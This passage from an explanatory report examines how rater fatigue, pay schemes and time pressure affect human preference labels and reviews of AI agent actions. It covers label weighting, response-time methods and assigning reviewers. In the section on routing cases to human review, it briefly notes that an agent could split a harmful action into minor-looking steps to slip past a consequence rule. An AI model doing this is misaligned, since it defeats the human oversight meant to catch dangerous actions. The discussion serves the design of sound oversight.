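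Many pay experiments measure how long people keep working rather than how well they judge. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowd work, and *Daily Turking* (2021) both describe research by Difallah and colleagues in which bonuses for completing a set number of tasks were the best way to keep people working. Such a bonus also pays people to continue when they are tired. *In Crowd Veritas* also reports that pay affected whether people abandoned a task, but not whether they returned for a second round of a study. None of this research compared the accuracy of preference labels under hourly pay and pay per item.

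Threatening to reject poor work doesn't seem to help either. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, workers were no more accurate under a strict acceptance threshold than under a lenient one.

Liu and colleagues, who proposed checking raters with hidden repeats, also studied in theory how to base pay on those checks. They compared a single bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both fall short of what an employer could achieve by observing quality directly. Checking four times as many labels cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its original size with steadily rising pay, but only to about half with a single bonus. The theory assumes that raters can choose how careful to be, but exhausted raters may not be able to. Paying for self-consistency would also reward a rater who always picks the longer response.

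A company can let raters choose when to view disturbing material, reveal it gradually, or decline it without losing pay. The company should record which items they skip, so that it doesn't mistake the views of raters who can tolerate the material for the views of all raters.

### Changing which cases people see

Software can take over many routine approvals. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more of the planted commands than the human testers did. But if software removes most of the dangers, reviewing what is left becomes harder for people.

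If 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and the software blocks 89 of them, 11 dangerous requests remain among the 9,911 that get through, or about one in 900. The reviewer in the earlier example, who has a d′ of 2 and considers both kinds of error equally bad, catches 10% of dangerous requests when they make up 1% of the total. At one in 900, the same reviewer catches less than 1%, even when fully rested.

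Companies would do better to choose cases for human review by their possible consequences. Any action that deletes data, spends money or sends information outside the company could go to a person, even if the software classifies it as safe. The reviewer then sees fewer requests and knows that each one matters. The rule for what counts as consequential becomes the weak point, because an agent could split one harmful action into several steps that each look minor.

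Sending difficult items to rested raters should improve the labels, but it will make the records misleading about the effect of fatigue. If rested raters get 80% of the hard items right and tired raters get 85% of the easy ones right, fatigue will appear to improve accuracy. Assigning a random tenth of the items without regard to difficulty would let the company compare rested and tired raters fairly.

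A second reviewer helps more if they work under different conditions from the first. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of dangers on calm shifts and 50% on rushed ones, and half of all shifts are rushed. One reviewer misses 30% overall. Two reviewers on the same shift will both miss 13%, while two on unrelated shifts will both miss 9%. But each may look less carefully if they expect the other to catch any problem, and the second may simply agree with the first if they can see the first verdict. Asking for an independent answer first is not enough if people can then change it, as the doctors in the heart-sound trial did, so the system has to keep and use the original answers.

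If no rested reviewer is available, the safest default is usually to delay the action. That works for deleting a folder but not for an agent halfway through moving a live database, so developers have to define a safe stopping point for each kind of task. However, people frustrated by delays may loosen the definition of "rested" or switch off the checks.

### Weighting labels by state

When a company already has the labels, it can give less weight to those from people who were probably tired. One way is to extend the Dawid–Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It works out the true labels and each rater's accuracy together:

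1. Take the majority label for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probable truth, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

The extended version estimates a separate accuracy p(r, s) for rater r in state s. For a question with two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely beforehand, it gives:

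ln(P(A) / P(B)) = sum of ±ln(p(r, s) / (1 − p(r, s)))

Each label for A adds its weight to the total, and each label for B subtracts its weight. A label from a fresh rater who is 90% accurate has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. A label from a tired rater who is 70% accurate has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. At 50% accuracy the weight is zero, because the label is no better than a coin flip.

| Labels | More probable answer | Probability |
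|---|---|---|
| One fresh for A, two tired for B | A | 62% |
| One fresh for A, three tired for B | B | 59% |
| One fresh and two tired, all for A | A | 98% |

An ordinary Dawid–Skene model doesn't account for whether a rater was tired when giving a label. If everyone is fresh half the time and tired the other half, it estimates each person's accuracy at 80% and gives all their labels a weight of 1.39. In the first row, it would assign an 80% probability to the two tired raters' answer, which is probably wrong.

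Weighting improves the final labels less than the difference in weights suggests. When each item has one label from a fresh rater and two from tired raters, a simple majority is right 87% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. The fresh rater alone would also be right 90% of the time, so the tired raters' labels only help to show how confident to be in the result.

For approvals, the model should estimate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately. The reviewer with the stricter criterion in the earlier table catches 69% of bad cases and objects to 7% of sound ones. An objection from that reviewer multiplies the odds that a case is bad by about 10, but an approval multiplies the odds that it is sound by only 3. For the fresh reviewer, both figures are 5. If the model discounted all of the stricter reviewer's judgments, it would give too little weight to their objections, which are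 their most informative judgments.

All of this requires several labels per item and a record of the rater's state, or at least of something related to it, such as hours since the last break. Few raters will produce enough labels in every state to estimate each accuracy well. Analysts can instead assume that a state changes everyone's log odds of being right by the same amount:

ln(p(r, s) / (1 − p(r, s))) = a(r) + b(s)

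Here a(r) is the rater's usual level and b(s) is the effect of the state.

Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison. An analyst can then put the state into the reward model itself, for example:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(β(s) × [r(A) − r(B)] + γ(s) × [length(A) − length(B)])

A low β(s) means labels given in state s depend less on quality, and a positive γ(s) means they lean toward longer answers. Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 for rested raters makes their judgments the standard. The developer then trains the AI only on the scores r. This method can correct a bias toward longer answers, but not a bias the analyst didn't think to include in the model.

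### Learning from response times

A label shows which response a rater chose. The time the rater took may also show how strong the preference was, because in the drift-diffusion model, strong preferences produce quick choices.

This matters when raters disagree. Suppose three quarters of raters mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5, and the rest strongly prefer B, with a drift of 2 toward B. With boundaries at ±1, A wins 55% of the choices even though the average drift favors B. The raters who prefer B decide in about half the time, so a method that uses response times can detect that their preference is stronger.

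Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that choices and response times together can reveal the average preference even if each anonymous rater gives only one label. They tested the method on 13,793 choices between money now and money later, and compared its results with the average of preferences fitted separately to each of 98 people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method scored about 0.998, while choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994.

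The proof requires everyone to have the same boundary, but hurry changes a person's boundary. If boundaries vary, the method estimates the lowest one, because it relies on the fastest responses. A few rushed raters could therefore set the estimate for everyone, making a careful person's slow answer look like near indifference. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden variation is "not harmless" and suggest estimating a separate boundary for each recorded group, such as people using the same interface. Timers and hours worked could also define groups, but only if the company recorded them.

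Related methods have similar limits. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to adapt a reward model to new raters, but assumes fixed boundaries. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) prevents small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned rewards, but halving a deadline could cause a large one.

*ResponseRank* makes weaker assumptions. It ranks response times only within a group, such as one rater's labels, so a slow reader isn't compared with a fast one. With simulated times, it matched standard training using 61–83% of the data. Real times from the MultiPref dataset didn't help, perhaps because they included the time raters spent on extra questions and written justifications. Agreement between raters worked better as a sign of strong preference and raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points. But raters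 who are tired in the same way may also agree, so this signal could reinforce a shared error.

### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

Software could also use estimates of raters' states to decide who gets the next item. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* simulated this with groups of 30 annotators. Fatigue began after 50 items and rose one level every 20 items after that, and each level lowered accuracy by an assumed 2% or 4%. Choosing annotators by mood, fatigue and past accuracy produced 37% or 42% more correct labels than choosing by past accuracy alone. The accuracy of the models trained on those labels rose by only 2.5% or 3.7%.

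The gain in correct labels was large mainly because the software was compared with a system that looks only at past accuracy. Such a system can keep giving work to its best annotators until they are exhausted, while others sit idle. Dividing the 816 items in a simulated day equally among 30 people would give each about 27, too few for anyone to reach the first level of fatigue. A simple daily limit might therefore have achieved much of the benefit. The software also had access to the rule that produced the simulated errors, whereas a real company would have to estimate it from noisy records.

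### Whose judgments become the standard

Any method that removes or discounts labels can remove people's views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that more consistent raters judged prompts as more harmful, so filtering out the others would change what the dataset treats as harmful. They leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. Dropping labels from night shifts could have a similar effect if most night workers live in one country. A filter based on speed could exclude people reading in a second language.

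The Dawid–Skene model has this problem too, because it treats the consensus as the truth. A rested person who sincerely disagrees with the consensus on a third of items gets a weight of 0.69, compared with 2.20 for someone who disagrees on a tenth. For preferences, it would be fairer to ignore a(r) and adjust only for b(s), estimated by comparing people's tired labels with their own rested ones. Someone with unusual tastes would then keep full weight when rested.

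Weighting also can't repair a bias that everyone shares. If all the labels come from hurried people, the model has nothing to compare them with. If most do, and they make the same mistake, the model may estimate that the few unhurried raters are inaccurate. Seeded items can prevent this for factual questions, but not for questions of taste, which have no answer key.

Correcting ratings for fatigue, time pressure or stress requires choosing which state of the rater counts as the standard. For factual accuracy and safety, it makes sense to use the state in which raters do best on seeded items, usually a rested one. The choice is harder for preferences. A rested rater may like a thorough answer that would be useless to someone up at two in the morning with a sick child. A hurried rater's preference for a short answer might represent that reader better, even though it came from poor working conditions.

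A developer can score the same responses under both standards to find where the rankings differ. The choice of standard matters only in those cases, and the developer could then ask people who need the answer which response helped them more.
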